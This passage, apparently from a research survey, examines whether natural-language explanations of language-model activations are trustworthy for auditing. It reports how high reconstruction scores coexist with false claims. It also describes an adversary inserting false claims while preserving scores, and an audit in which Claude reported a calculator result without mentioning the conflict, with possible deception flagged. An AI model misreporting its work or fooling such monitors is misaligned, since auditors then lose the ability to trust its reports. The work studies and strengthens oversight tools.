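Šekrst and Geld argue that the reconstructor responds to how close a claim brings its estimate to the real activation, not to whether the claim is true. A false claim about the right subject moves the estimate closer, so deleting it makes the reconstruction worse. Deleting true claims makes it worse still, because they tend to bring the estimate closest. They also note that if the score penalized false claims, the number of false claims should fall during training, but in the Claude NLAs it stayed about the same.

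Dingeto changed claims instead of deleting them. For each specific claim in an explanation, Dingeto substituted a false alternative and measured the effect on reconstruction:

importance of claim c = r(z) − r(z with c changed)

Here r is a reconstruction score that is 0 at chance and 1 for a perfect match. The NLA for Qwen2.5-7B had an r of 0.84, but only 2.1% of its 1,517 specific claims lowered r by more than 0.05 when Dingeto changed them. The 2.1% is a lower bound because the method is not very sensitive. In a related check, the method detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time.

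The deletion and substitution results are compatible because reconstruction seems to depend mostly on the gist of an explanation. Suppose an explanation of a text about Korean history names King Jungjong. Deleting that claim also removes a sign that the text is about Korean history, while replacing the name with another Korean king's leaves the sign in place. Dingeto also found that the score stayed high after a paraphrase but fell sharply when the content words were hidden, which supports this reading.

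The activation may contain few details of the text. Dingeto found that linear probes recovered specific facts only about a third as accurately as the gist. If the activation doesn't record which king the text mentions, reconstruction can't distinguish a correct name from an invented one.

### High scores from false statements

Denamganaï cites an experiment that separates reconstruction from truth more directly. Researchers trained two NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B that differed only in the warm start. They asked Claude for its usual descriptions for one and for false statements about the text for the other. Both NLAs then went through the same reinforcement learning, and a language model judged whether the NLAs' statements were plausible, meaning true of the text.

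| Warm start | FVE after warm start | Final FVE | Plausible statements after warm start | Plausible statements at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual descriptions | 0.61 | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| False descriptions | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

The NLA with the false start ended up reconstructing activations almost as well as the ordinary NLA, but 99.3% of its statements were still implausible, only slightly less than before its reconstruction improved. In the ordinary NLA, the share of plausible statements fell by almost two thirds.

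One likely reason is that the false statements contained useful clues. Claude almost always quoted the last word of the text correctly, even when told to make everything false, and the last word is especially important for reconstruction. Many of the false statements also stayed close to the text's subject. The reconstructor could have learned to use these clues and ignore the rest, or learned which false statements go with which texts.

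The experiment refutes the idea that training for reconstruction will make an NLA's statements true regardless of where the training starts. It doesn't show that a good NLA for a larger model would write falsehoods, because the experiment used one fairly small model and most of the ordinary NLA's statements were implausible too.

In *Cycle-Consistent Activation Oracles*, Slava Chalnev had a verbalizer describe 1,000 activations from Qwen3-8B, turned each description back into an activation, and looked for the closest match among the 1,000. In 95.7% of cases, the closest match was the original activation. Chalnev writes that this mostly confirms that the translation into text and back works, not that the descriptions are good.

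The result is less impressive than it sounds, because picking one item out of 1,000 takes only about ten bits of information, or ten yes-or-no answers. Chalnev's verbalizer described a text in which Alice gives apples to Bob as one in which Sarah gives away marbles. The names and objects are wrong, but the description is still enough to identify the right activation if no other text in the pool has a woman giving away things that someone is counting.

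A description that reconstructs the activation well can also leave out information the activation contains. When the target model was about to answer an arithmetic problem, the descriptions mostly mentioned numbers such as 5, 10 and 12, whatever the answer was. But for problems of medium difficulty, a linear probe on the same activations predicted the first digit of the answer correctly every time.

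### Identifying a state and describing its role

Anyone can easily spot the wrong names in Chalnev's example by comparing them with the text. Šekrst and Geld are more concerned about claims that nobody can check this way, such as claims about what an internal state does. Their example is the explanation that an activation responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that this is the model deciding to soften bad news.

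The part of the explanation about the words identifies the state, because it helps the reconstructor narrow down the possible activations. The part about bad news describes the state's role. If the first part is enough for the reconstructor to recover the activation, deleting the second would leave the score unchanged. Replacing the second part with a false claim, such as that the model is estimating the reader's social class, might also leave the score unchanged. Reconstruction tests only whether the text contains enough information to recover the activation, and a text can contain that information without correctly describing what the activation does.

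Their other example is a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. "The state where Dallas is" and "the Lone Star State" both identify Texas, but only the description that mentions Dallas explains how the model got from the question to the answer. If a reconstructor recovered only Texas from each description, both would get the same score. Replacing the model's Texas feature with a California one is a better test, because the answer would have stayed the same if the feature had played no part in it.

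Šekrst and Geld concede that claims about a state's role can affect reconstruction. In the rhyming experiment, changing "rabbit" to "mouse" moved the estimate enough to change the model's output. But they argue that such a claim improves the score only by moving the estimate in the right direction, so a false claim that moves it the same way would score just as well.

Given this argument, we can't infer from a high score that a description is true, but the score may still be useful for testing claims about roles. The activation may encode what the model is about to do. If it contains a plan to soften bad news, a reconstructor that has learned to recognize such plans will estimate the activation less accurately from text about social class than from text about the plan. We would need experiments to find out how often this happens, because the deletion test covered only claims about the text.

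Šekrst and Geld propose a way to test whether the reconstruction score supports an individual claim about a role. A researcher changes the claim and runs both versions of the explanation through the reconstructor. If the two estimates of the activation are the same, the score doesn't support the claim, and the researcher should mark it as unverified. If they differ, the researcher can steer the target model with the difference, as in the rhyming experiment, and check whether its behavior changes as expected if the claim is true. Šekrst and Geld also want explanations to list claims about roles separately, so that readers can see which part the score supports.

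### Swapping the words

Denamganaï proves that no reconstruction score can guarantee that people will understand an explanation correctly, by showing that the meaning of the words can change while the score stays the same.

The earlier NLA wrote "dogs" for (1, 0) and "baking" for (−1, 0). We can swap the two words whenever the verbalizer writes them and have the reconstructor swap them back before it reads them.

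| | Original NLA | NLA with swapped words |
|---|---|---|
| Text for the activation about dogs | "dogs" | "baking" |
| Estimate from that text | (0.8, 0.6) | (0.8, 0.6) |
| Text for the activation from the recipe | "baking" | "dogs" |
| Estimate from that text | (−0.96, 0.28) | (−0.96, 0.28) |
| FVE | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| True descriptions | 2 of 2 | 0 of 2 |

The same thing works for any number of texts. Let AV be the verbalizer, AR the reconstructor, and σ any rule that replaces each possible text with a different one, without ever giving two texts the same replacement. The new verbalizer writes its text and then applies σ. The new reconstructor reverses σ, which we write as σ⁻¹, and then reads the text. Going from the activation to the text and back gives

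(AR ∘ σ⁻¹) ∘ (σ ∘ AV) = AR ∘ (σ⁻¹ ∘ σ) ∘ AV = AR ∘ AV

where ∘ means that the step on its right happens first. The rule and its reverse cancel out, so every estimate is the same as before, and so is any score that depends only on the estimates.

People who read the text don't reverse the rule. Someone who understands "dogs" and "baking" in the ordinary way would be right every time with the original NLA and wrong every time with the new one. Denamganaï writes this as

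J_M(σ ∘ AV) = J_{M∘σ}(AV)

where J_M is how well a reader M can tell true descriptions from false ones. Changing the verbalizer's words has the same effect on J_M as changing how the reader interprets them. A good result therefore requires the verbalizer and the reader to use words in the same way, and the reconstruction score can't detect whether they do.

The proof shows only what is possible, and Denamganaï notes that reconstruction and readability may still go together in the NLAs that people actually train. One good reason to expect this is that the reconstructor starts as a copy of a model that already understands English, so "dogs" is an easier clue to dogs than "baking" is. Another is the KL penalty, which differs between the two NLAs even though their reconstruction scores are the same. A verbalizer that learned from Claude to write "dogs" would incur a large penalty for writing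 "baking" instead.

But the penalty helps preserve whatever the verbalizer learned from Claude's descriptions during the warm start, including any errors. If the verbalizer had learned to write "baking" for texts about dogs, the penalty would discourage it from switching to the correct word.

### What a high score still shows

If a verbalizer wrote the same text for every activation, the reconstructor could not tell the activations apart. Its best estimate would be the average activation, which gives an FVE of 0. An FVE of 0.7 therefore shows that the explanations depend on the activations and carry a lot of information about them. Like a swapped-activation control, the score rules out stock answers that would fit any activation.

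A high reconstruction score doesn't rule out text inversion. A verbalizer that copied the input word for word would let the reconstructor rebuild the activation very well, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues and Chalnev point out. The explanations from the Claude NLAs sometimes quote the input, but they cannot reproduce all of it because they are shorter than 500 tokens and the training texts were longer. A summary of the input could still earn a high score without mentioning anything else that the model represents.

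FVE is also an average over many activations, most of them from ordinary text. An NLA with an FVE of 0.75 may do much worse on an unusual activation that an auditor is investigating. The auditor can measure the reconstruction error for that activation, but a small error would not show which statements in the explanation are true.

### Rewarding more than the best single guess

In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) try to improve the explanations by changing what training rewards. They first repeated the standard training on Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-3-12B and Apertus-v1.5-8B. As FVE rose, a language model could answer more questions correctly from the explanations, but the explanations also contained more unsupported claims and more writing defects. FVE had a correlation of 0.78 to 0.96 with a combined index of these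 flaws. Any two quantities that rise during training will be correlated, so this doesn't prove that better reconstruction causes the flaws.

They then identify useful information that the standard reward ignores. Suppose an activation is equally likely to be (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) or (0, −1), which we can think of as right, left, up and down. An explanation that says "horizontal" rules out up and down. But right and left average to (0, 0), just as all four directions do. For activations and estimates of length 1, the lowest expected error is

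2 − 2‖μ‖

where μ is the average of the activations that fit the explanation. This is 2 with or without the word "horizontal", so the verbalizer gets no reward for writing it.

Their alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a hint. It receives the explanation together with a noisy version of the activation,

x = a · h + b · ε, with a² + b² = 1

where ε is random noise, and it has to work out what the noise was. Suppose the activation is (1, 0), the signal and the noise have equal weight, and x happens to be (0.5, 0.5). From x alone, right and up are equally likely, and the best estimate of the activation is about (0.30, 0.30), with a squared error of 0.58. The word "horizontal" rules out up, which moves the best estimate to about (0.61, 0) and reduces the error to 0.15. The verbalizer now has a reason to write it.

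The full reward adds up the errors over many noise levels, from almost pure noise to almost no noise:

R(h, z) = −½ ∫ E‖ε − ε̂(x, λ, z)‖² dλ

Here ε̂ is the reconstructor's estimate of the noise, E is the average over random noise, and λ = log(a²/b²) runs from −8 to 8. Apart from a term that doesn't depend on the explanation, R is a lower bound on the log-probability of the activation given the explanation. In the example, "horizontal" raises the reward by about log 2, because halving the number of possible activations doubles the probability of the right one.

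Flow-NLA's explanations were about as useful as the standard ones on average, and the share of unsupported or contradicted claims was lower for all three models. For Gemma, that share fell from 77.8% to 60.8%. However, the explanations became slightly worse for predicting whether Qwen or Apertus would answer a request, refuse it or ask for clarification. Lek and colleagues caution that language models did all the judging, and that other differences between the experiments may have contributed to the results.

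It is unclear why the new reward should reduce false claims. The argument about right and left shows that the old reward ignored some useful information, not that it encouraged made-up claims. Denamganaï's word swap is also a problem for Flow-NLA, because a reconstructor that reversed the swap would make exactly the same noise estimates. Lek and colleagues acknowledge that their reward can still favor unsupported wording. Training could reward claims that the source text supports, but they expect this would bias explanations away from what can be extracted from the activation alone.

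## Checking statements against the text and against close false alternatives

An auditor can't use a reconstruction score to decide which sentences of an explanation to believe. But many of those sentences are about the text the target model was reading, so anyone who has the text can check them.

In one text from the tests by Lek and colleagues, Jonn Hart is the stage name of a person whose real name is Di'Jonn Grizzell. Given an activation for that text, an NLA for Qwen2.5-7B gave the full name as both Kristopher Ellis and Tracy Ellzell, and the last name as Scott Gellell. Its output was right that the text gives someone's real name. All three names were wrong, although two of them end much like "Grizzell".

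### Themes, details and repetition

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for patterns in errors like these. They used Claude Haiku 4.5 to check each claim made by the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 against the text and to judge how specific the claim was. For a text about Korean historical records, the claims ranged from a theme (records of the Joseon dynasty) to a named person (Jungjong) and supposed quotations.

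Claims about themes were right more often than claims about details. Most false claims were still related to the text. For example, the NLA wrote that the text about Korean records referred to the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, a source the text does not mention.

The researchers also compared the explanation at the last token of each text with the explanations at the tokens just before it, ten positions in all. Claims that recurred across positions were more likely to be true. The researchers therefore read explanations for their themes and give a specific claim more weight when it appears at several tokens.

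Nearby activations share most of their context, so a verbalizer could repeat the same mistake at all of them. It could also mention certain themes regardless of the text. The study of Claude's unexpected switches into other languages included a check for this second problem. In five transcripts, Claude switched to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic or Spanish. The NLA's text mentioned the right language well before each switch, while mentions of other foreign languages stayed near zero. An NLA that tended to mention foreign languages in general would not produce this pattern.

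### How many claims are false

Lek and colleagues built a standard way to score explanations, in which a language model judge performs three separate tasks. In the first, the judge sees only the explanation and answers questions about the source text or the target model's response. In the second, it compares the explanation with the source and labels each claim as supported, contradicted or unsupported. In the third, it reads the explanation alone and counts writing defects, such as contradictions and filler.

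The table compares the NLAs that Anthropic released, new NLAs that Lek and colleagues trained with the standard reward, and Flow-NLA, their version with a different reward. The last column averages results over 12 kinds of question about the source, including its topic, sentiment, tense and language.

| Target model | NLA | Claims unsupported or contradicted | Share of the explanation they occupy | Questions answered correctly |
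|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Released | 92.6% | 74.8% | 79.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Standard reward | 83.7% | 68.3% | 79.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Flow-NLA | 71.9% | 54.7% | 80.3% |
| Gemma-3-12B | Released | 83.1% | 67.5% | 84.7% |
| Gemma-3-12B | Standard reward | 77.8% | 44.2% | 84.2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | Flow-NLA | 60.8% | 33.8% | 83.8% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | Standard reward | 81.3% | 41.5% | 77.5% |
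| Apertus-v1.5-8B | Flow-NLA | 72.8% | 38.9% | 78.4% |
| Gemma-3-27B | Released | 76.3% | 55.4% | 85.7% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Released | 76.4% | 56.9% | 82.7% |

Even Flow-NLA, which has the lowest rate for each model it covers, gets most of its claims wrong by this standard. For the released Qwen NLA, 7.4% of claims are supported, and there is some independent evidence for this figure. Denamganaï cites the experiment with true and false warm starts, in which a different judge found only 7.6% of an ordinary Qwen NLA's claims plausible.

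These rates limit how much repetition can help. By Bayes' rule,

odds that a recurring claim is true = odds that any claim is true × (how often true claims recur / how often false claims recur)

About 24% of the claims from the released NLA for Gemma-3-27B are supported, which gives odds of 0.31. If true claims recurred three times as often as false ones, a recurring claim would have odds of 0.93, or a 48% probability of being true. The factor of three is only an illustration, but it shows that a recurring claim can be about twice as likely to be true as an average claim and still be false about half the time.

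The results differ on how training affects the rate of false claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate for the Claude NLAs was substantial but roughly flat. In the standard runs by Lek and colleagues, the share of bad claims or the share of text they occupied had risen by up to 11 percentage points late in training. The studies used different target models, judges and warm-start descriptions, so it is unclear which difference matters.

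The high rates of bad claims are compatible with the last column of the table because most of the 12 kinds of question are about broad properties of the text. Someone who reads three wrong names for Jonn Hart can still tell that the text is in English, in the present tense and about a person.

Lek and colleagues therefore added a harder test with 658 pairs of similar texts. In their example, one text says that Alice lent Bob a book, the other says that Bob lent Alice a book, and the question is who lent it. Without an explanation, the judge did no better than chance. With the right explanation, the log-probability of the correct answer rose by 0.19 to 0.29 at the start of training and by 0.31 to 0.49 later. The maximum possible rise is log 2, or 0.69, because there are two possible answers. The later rise takes the typical probability of the correct answer from 0.50 to between 0.68 and 0.82.

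So the explanations came to contain more information that distinguishes similar texts, even as their claims became less reliable. This is a reason not to judge an explanation solely by its rate of true claims. Bazzani and Mossing also measure the percentage of accurate claims about the text, but only as a simple diagnostic alongside their main tests.

### Accuracy without vagueness

As with activation oracles, scoring only for truth would reward vague text. Zhao and colleagues give the example of a text saying that Carl Reiner hosted the 54th Directors Guild of America Awards on March 9, 2002. "An award ceremony was held" is true but leaves out the host, the date and which awards they were.

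They therefore scored their inverter's reconstructions on gist and detail separately. In the final stage of training, they favored reconstructions that led to correct answers about both gist and detail and contained the right names and numbers. On activations from Llama 3.1 8B, the best versions scored 0.625 on gist and 0.624 on detail, compared with 0.454 and 0.531 for the strongest earlier method.

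As a side effect of the training, the share of outputs that consisted largely of repeated phrases rose from 1.5% to 36.6% in the version with the best gist score. An inverter's content score can apparently improve while its text becomes harder to read.

These results also complicate the advice to trust themes over details. The trained verbalizers that answer questions directly did better on detail than on gist. LIT, for example, scored 0.53 on detail and 0.42 on gist. The two sets of questions may differ in difficulty, and some details may be easier to guess. Still, the pattern in the Claude NLAs concerns the claims that appear in an NLA's output, so it doesn't show that activations always hold themes more reliably than details.

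### Comparing a verbalizer with a probe

When an NLA gets a name wrong, the name may be missing from the activation, or the verbalizer may have failed to convey it. Dingeto calls the first a storage gap and the second a readout gap. To tell them apart, Dingeto used a linear probe to measure how much of each blank's known value was in the activations of the small models that read template texts.

The verbalizer confidently stated a value for every blank, but its accuracy varied widely:

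| What the activation held | How often the verbalizer was right |
|---|---|
| A value that a probe could recover fully | 44–96%, depending on the training run |
| A value that a probe recovered in part | 15–26% |
| Nothing, because the target had not reached that blank | No better than chance |

In the marketplace texts, probes recovered the partly available values 55% to 72% of the time, while the verbalizer recovered them 15% to 26% of the time, so its shortfall is mainly a failure of readout. Even where a probe recovered the value fully, some verbalizers stated it correctly less than half the time. But for the released Qwen NLA, Dingeto attributes most of the missing details to storage. An auditor who sees only the text of an explanation can't tell whether a missing detail wasn't stored in the activation or was stored but not read out.

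Dingeto's remedy, RECAP, changes the target model. During the target's training, small linear classifiers predict chosen details from its activations, and the target is penalized when they fail. This encourages it to store those details in a form that linear classifiers can recover. In the small models, new verbalizers then gave the chosen details correctly almost every time.

The effect was weaker on Pythia-160M, a small pretrained language model. A new verbalizer stated the chosen content correctly 44% to 46% of the time, while the version without RECAP almost never did. The probes were more useful than the verbalizer here. A probe used to score the verbalizer's claims separated true from false with an AUC of 0.96, compared with 0.82 without RECAP.

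Dingeto then had an adversary insert false claims into the explanations while keeping the reconstruction score as high as possible. The adversary avoided about 87% of the drop in score that the false claims would otherwise have caused. The probe still detected them with an AUC of 0.95 on the RECAP model, but only 0.51, or chance, on the ordinary one. This strongly supports checking claims against the activation with an independent probe. However, developers have to choose the content in advance and train the target model accordingly, so RECAP offers little help with an objective that nobody thought to look for.

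### Choosing between a true account and close rivals

A count of false claims doesn't show whether someone who reads an explanation will come away with the right idea. Denamganaï tests this with lineups, in which a reader has to pick out a true account from several false ones. The lineups come from real conversations with chatbots, 96 for Qwen2.5-7B and 93 for Gemma-3-12B:

1. A language model reads the conversation and writes a short, true account of one aspect of it: the topic, the kind of exchange, what the user did or what the assistant did.
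2. The same model edits this account into as many as eight rivals. Each rival changes one or two claims to something that does not appear in the conversation, such as "copyright" instead of "trademark".
3. A judge compares each rival with the true account while looking at the conversation. The rival stays only if the judge prefers the true account whichever of the two comes first.
4. A reader ranks the accounts using only its own evidence, such as the NLA's explanation. Its score is the share of rivals that it ranks below the true account, with ties counting one half.

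The judge has to compare the two accounts in both orders because it tends to favor whichever comes first. When Denamganaï gave it two true accounts, it chose the same one in both orders only 28% of the time.

The false alternatives are all edits of the same account, so a reader may be able to pick out the original from the wording alone and score above the 0.5 expected by chance. Denamganaï therefore reports the rescaled gain, (score − floor) / (1 − floor), where the floor is the reader's score on the same lineup with evidence from a different conversation.

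For example, one reader used the reconstructor from Gemma's NLA to compare Qwen's explanations with paraphrased accounts. It scored 0.721 against a floor of 0.699, so its gain was 0.022 / 0.301, or about 7%. The language model with the 12% gain was given the same explanations and the original wording of the accounts. It got more information from the explanations, even though it scored only 0.615.

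The language model picks one account instead of ranking them all. If it picks one of eight rivals, the true account loses to that rival and ties with the other seven. Each tie counts as half a win, so the score is 3.5 / 8, or about 0.44. A score of 0.615 therefore corresponds to picking the true account about 32% of the time, compared with 22% when the model read the wrong explanation. These figures are rough because many lineups had fewer than eight rivals.

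In an easier version, the false accounts were true descriptions of other conversations, so the reader only had to recognize the right conversation. For Qwen, readers of the explanation or the activation gained 58% to 74%, except for a small model trained to judge whether one text implies another, which did hardly better than its floor.

The gains were much smaller against close false alternatives. The table shows results with the true account in its original wording and paraphrased. The paraphrase prevents a reader from identifying the true account by matching words.

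| Target model | Evidence and reader | Gain, original wording | Gain, paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Conversation, read by a language model | 99.7% | 91.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | NLA explanation, read by a language model | 12.0% | 12.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | NLA explanation, compared through the NLA's own reconstructor | 17.8% | 2.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Activation, read by a linear probe | 17.3% | 4.9% |
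| Gemma-3-12B | NLA explanation, read by a language model | 26% | 25% |

A reader of the explanation can therefore usually tell which conversation it came from, but often can't tell whether that conversation was about a trademark or a copyright. The language model's gains are small but statistically significant, and they remain after the paraphrase. The reconstructor's and probe's gains mostly disappear, which suggests that both were responding to wording.

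Other verbalizers did not do better. On Gemma, an activation oracle's answers gave the language model a gain of 19%. Denamganaï asked the oracle only to "Describe this text." and took the activation from a layer the oracle was not trained on, so a specific question and a layer from its training might have worked better. The logit lens, which lists the words an activation would make most likely if it came from the last layer, gave a gain of at most 7%.

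The score from the conversation is near-perfect partly because step 3 removes any rival that a judge with the conversation fails to reject. But the small text-implication model also gained 63% from the conversation, so the differences between the accounts were not especially subtle.

The lineups don't show where the information was lost. Each activation came from a single token near the end of a conversation, and it may not have held the detail that a rival changed. The probe's low gain suggests that the activations lacked such details, but it predicted a general summary vector for the conversation. A probe trained on one particular detail might have found more.

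Results looked better for the pairs of similar texts in the study by Lek and colleagues, where explanations covered roughly 45% to 70% of the possible rise in log-probability. However, the two measures are on different scales, and the texts also differed. Many of the source texts in these pairs seem to be short, like the sentence about Jonn Hart, and the answer could depend on any difference between two separately written texts. In a lineup, the reader has to notice one or two altered claims about a whole conversation.

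The lineups also don't test how Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use an NLA. They read explanations at many tokens and look for repeated themes, while each reader in a lineup gets one explanation. However, most readers without the conversation gained significantly only on accounts of what kind of exchange it was and what the assistant did, which fits their advice. A lineup test with explanations from ten or fifty tokens would show how much repetition adds.

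### Statements that nobody can check

Auditors mostly want to know things that the text doesn't settle, such as what the model suspects or plans. Denamganaï quotes a pessimistic view from WorkspaceBench, a benchmark for intermediate steps in a model's reasoning. Its developers found that almost every NLA explanation contained a claim that the surrounding text contradicted, and concluded that if the claims they could check were largely false, the claims they couldn't check deserved little confidence.

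This inference is reasonable because the same verbalizer writes both claims about the text and claims nobody can check from the same activation, and its training doesn't reward truth for either. Claims about the text should also be easier to get right, because the target model has just processed it. Denamganaï argues that an NLA that gets these wrong has provided no evidence that it is right about the claims nobody can check.

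But accuracy on one kind of claim is an imperfect guide to accuracy on another, because a person's name may leave only a faint trace in an activation, while a plan that affects the next sentence may leave a strong one. In one WorkspaceBench example, the target model had to give the chemical symbol for element 26. The hidden step was "iron", a word that appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. The NLAs revealed much of this kind of hidden content, even though their explanations also contained false claims, so an explanation can be wrong about the text and still be right about something the text leaves out. This doesn't prove that the NLAs reported the target's state, because a knowledgeable reader could infer "iron" from the prompt.

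Reading for themes also requires extrapolation when the claims are about the model's thinking, because Fraser-Taliente and colleagues state that their findings about themes and repetition cover only claims about the input. A verbalizer could repeatedly write "the model suspects a test" regardless of the activations it is given. An auditor needs to know how often that theme appears when the model has no reason to suspect a test before giving it weight.

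In their own investigations, the researchers treat themes in the NLA's text as hypotheses to test. In one, they gave Claude Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem with the answer 491 and a calculator rigged to return 492. Claude reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The NLA's text suggested that Claude had worked out the answer in advance and relied on that instead of the calculator. They checked this with an attribution graph, which estimates how much each internal feature contributes to an output. The graph showed that Claude had computed an answer ending in 91 while reading the problem, and that this had more influence than the calculator's result.

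The NLA's text also mentioned deception, but only at the token where Claude misreported the result. The researchers took this to mean that Claude had noticed the discrepancy, not that it had planned to deceive anyone. The graph supports the account of where the number came from, but it doesn't settle whether "deception" accurately described Claude's state.

This example also shows how a claim can be false of the text but true of the model. If an NLA had written at the calculator's output that the result was 491, a judge with the transcript would have marked the claim as contradicted, even though 491 was the answer in Claude's internal state. Similarly, the prompt that led Claude to reply in Russian gave no good reason to think the user was Russian. A judge would have called the claim that the user was Russian unsupported, although it led the researchers to the faulty training data.

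The *Joseon Wangjo Sillok* is a harder case. This is the Korean name for the Annals of the Joseon Dynasty, so a model reading about Korean historical records might well represent it, but the verbalizer could equally have supplied the title from its own knowledge. Either way, the claim that the text mentions this title is false. Only evidence from the activation could show whether the target model represented it.

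A sparse autoencoder can provide such evidence. It is a separate tool that breaks an activation into a small number of learned features, many of which correspond to recognizable concepts. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues generally found strong agreement between these features and the NLA's explanations, even though many of the explanations' specific claims about the text were false. But the features tend to be broader than the claims. A feature for Korean history would support an explanation's theme without showing whether the model represented a particular book or king.

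The scores for false claims mostly cover claims about the input text, because Lek and colleagues tell their judge not to assess predictions about later text or claims about hidden computation. An error rate of 76% or 93% therefore applies to an NLA's claims about the input text, and the rate for its claims about the model's internal processing could be higher or lower.

Denamganaï points out that an explanation with false claims can still help an auditor if its true claims distinguish the right account from competing ones. The three wrong names for Jonn Hart would help someone decide whether the text gave a person's real name or birthplace, but would be little help in deciding what the name was.

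## Hidden reasoning in answers given without working

When a language model writes out its reasoning before it answers, people can read the steps. When it answers at once, any reasoning has to happen in its activations. The more a model can do this way, the harder it is for developers to understand its motives or catch dangerous plans, as Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) points out. (CoT stands for chain of thought, the usual name for written reasoning.)

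A verbalizer might make some of those hidden steps readable. Hu and Greenblatt (2026) tested this in *Can Activation Verbalizers Surface an Internal Chain of Thought?*, using about 900 competition math problems, roughly two thirds from US middle schools and the rest from Hungarian high schools. They told three target models, Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.3-70B, to give only the answer. The prompt included ten examples and stated each problem five times, which modestly improves accuracy. They took the activation at the last token before the answer, about two thirds of the way through the layers, and had the released NLA for that model describe it.

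### Seven grades for one explanation

One of the clearest explanations came from a problem that asked for the slope of the line through (6, 9) and (−1, −5). The working is

slope = (9 − (−5)) / (6 − (−1)) = 14/7 = 2

and Gemma answered 2. The NLA's text contained the slope formula, the value 14/7 and the answer 2. It also contained some noise, such as the value 1.5, and it never gave the two points.

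If we scored this text only on whether it contained Gemma's answer, it would pass. So would a text that listed several likely numbers and said nothing about slopes, and NLA texts often end with such a list. An auditor can already see the answer, so the score would mostly measure something nobody needs to know. Hu and Greenblatt therefore graded seven things separately:

| Grade | Question for the grader |
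|---|---|
| Output | Does the text predict the answer that the model gave? |
| Correct answer | Does it predict the right answer, even if the model gave another one? |
| Problem | Does it restate the problem accurately? |
| Method | Can a reader tell which approach the model took? |
| Values | Does it give the numbers that the model worked out along the way? |
| Coherence | Does it show reasoning that leads to the model's output? |
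| Mistake | Does it indicate a particular mistake that led to a wrong output? |

Each grade has five levels, from absent to strict. The output's grade is "ambiguous" if the text mentions the right number among several equally prominent ones, "lax" if a reader could pick out the right number with reasonable confidence, and "strict" if there is no competing number.

The grades for intermediate values and for method can differ on the same problem. In one problem, 12 scouts and 3 leaders each need 3 bottles of water. The NLA's text indicated the intermediate value of 15 people but little of the method. In another, about the diagonals of an octagon, it gave the formula n(n − 3)/2 and the answer 20, but no intermediate values.

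Claude Opus 4.7 graded every text five times, and Hu and Greenblatt used the median. They measured agreement between the runs with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. Alpha was 0.99 for the output, where a simple search for the number gives nearly the same result. The grades for coherence and mistakes, which matter most for hidden reasoning, were less reliable, with alphas of 0.71 and 0.52.

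### Right and wrong answers

Gemma solved only 15% of the problems and Llama 18%. When a problem is far too hard, a model may just guess, leaving no reasoning for an NLA to find. Hu and Greenblatt therefore focused on the 123 easiest problems, of which Gemma and Llama each solved 45. Qwen's NLA did much worse than the other two.

| What the NLA's text does | Gemma, 45 right | Gemma, 78 wrong | Llama, 45 right | Llama, 78 wrong |
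|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions the model's output | 84% | 47% | 78% | 38% |
| Singles out the output | 42% | 0% | 44% | 10% |
| At least hints at reasoning that could lead to the output | 76% | 14% | 60% | 21% |
| Resembles a chain of thought | 16% | 1% | 16% | 0% |
| At least hints at a mistake that could explain the output | – | 6% | – | 3% |

Gemma's NLA would have scored 84% on the problems Gemma solved if it had been tested only for the output. Only 16% of its texts for those problems, or about seven, resemble a chain of thought.

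Wrong answers are more informative than right ones. A textbook solution leads to the right answer, so someone who knows only the problem would find it hard to explain why a model said 561 instead of 6. An NLA that regularly explained such errors would reveal something about the model. But for Gemma's 763 wrong answers, only two texts identified a mistake that explained the output with reasonable confidence.

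The NLA may fail partly because Gemma has not yet computed its answer by the layer that the NLA reads. Linear probes correctly predicted the first token of Gemma's answer about 80% of the time at the last layer, but at the NLA's layer they did no better than always guessing "1". This evidence is tentative because Hu and Greenblatt had little data for training the probes.

Over the full set of problems, Gemma's NLA singled out a wrong output in 26 cases, and only one of those texts was reasonably coherent. When it singled out a correct output, 27% of the texts were reasonably coherent. The difference is therefore not just due to wrong answers being harder to predict.

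### The invented-steps hypothesis

The verbalizer could also have produced the text about the slope by recovering from the activation that the problem asks for a slope and that the answer is 2, then adding the formula from its own knowledge of geometry. The steps in an NLA's text would then be the verbalizer's guess at how someone would get from the problem to the answer. This would also explain why the steps mostly appear when the target is right, because it's easier to invent steps that lead to a correct answer.

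The value 14/7 is harder to explain this way, because it depends on the two points. The NLAs' texts usually reproduce the problem inaccurately, which suggests to Hu and Greenblatt that such values are in the activations. But a verbalizer may recover more of the problem than its text shows. If it recovered the points, it could have computed 14/7 itself.

The results fit badly with one simple version of the hypothesis, in which the verbalizer solves the problems independently and reports its own answers. If it did, it should often single out the correct answer when Gemma is wrong. It did this in only two cases, compared with 26 where it singled out Gemma's wrong output. The graders seem to have been reluctant to accept a prediction that the model's output contradicted. When Hu and Greenblatt told them that Gemma had answered correctly, five more cases qualified, which is still far fewer than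 26. So the verbalizer gets some information about Gemma's output from the activation, though it may still invent the steps.

Hu and Greenblatt found stronger evidence of invention in an activation oracle they tested on Qwen3-8B. Given the activations over the problem's text, the oracle reliably wrote convincing solutions that led to the right answer. It seemed to do so just as often when Qwen had got the problem badly wrong, so it was probably recovering the text from the activations and solving the problem itself.

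Even without those activations, the oracle sometimes solved a different problem. In one case, Qwen had correctly answered that 128 students need 16 teams of at most eight. The oracle explained, step by step, that 32 people make four groups of eight. All five graders gave this explanation the highest mark for coherence, although it led to 4 rather than 16. None of them had used the option to reason before grading.

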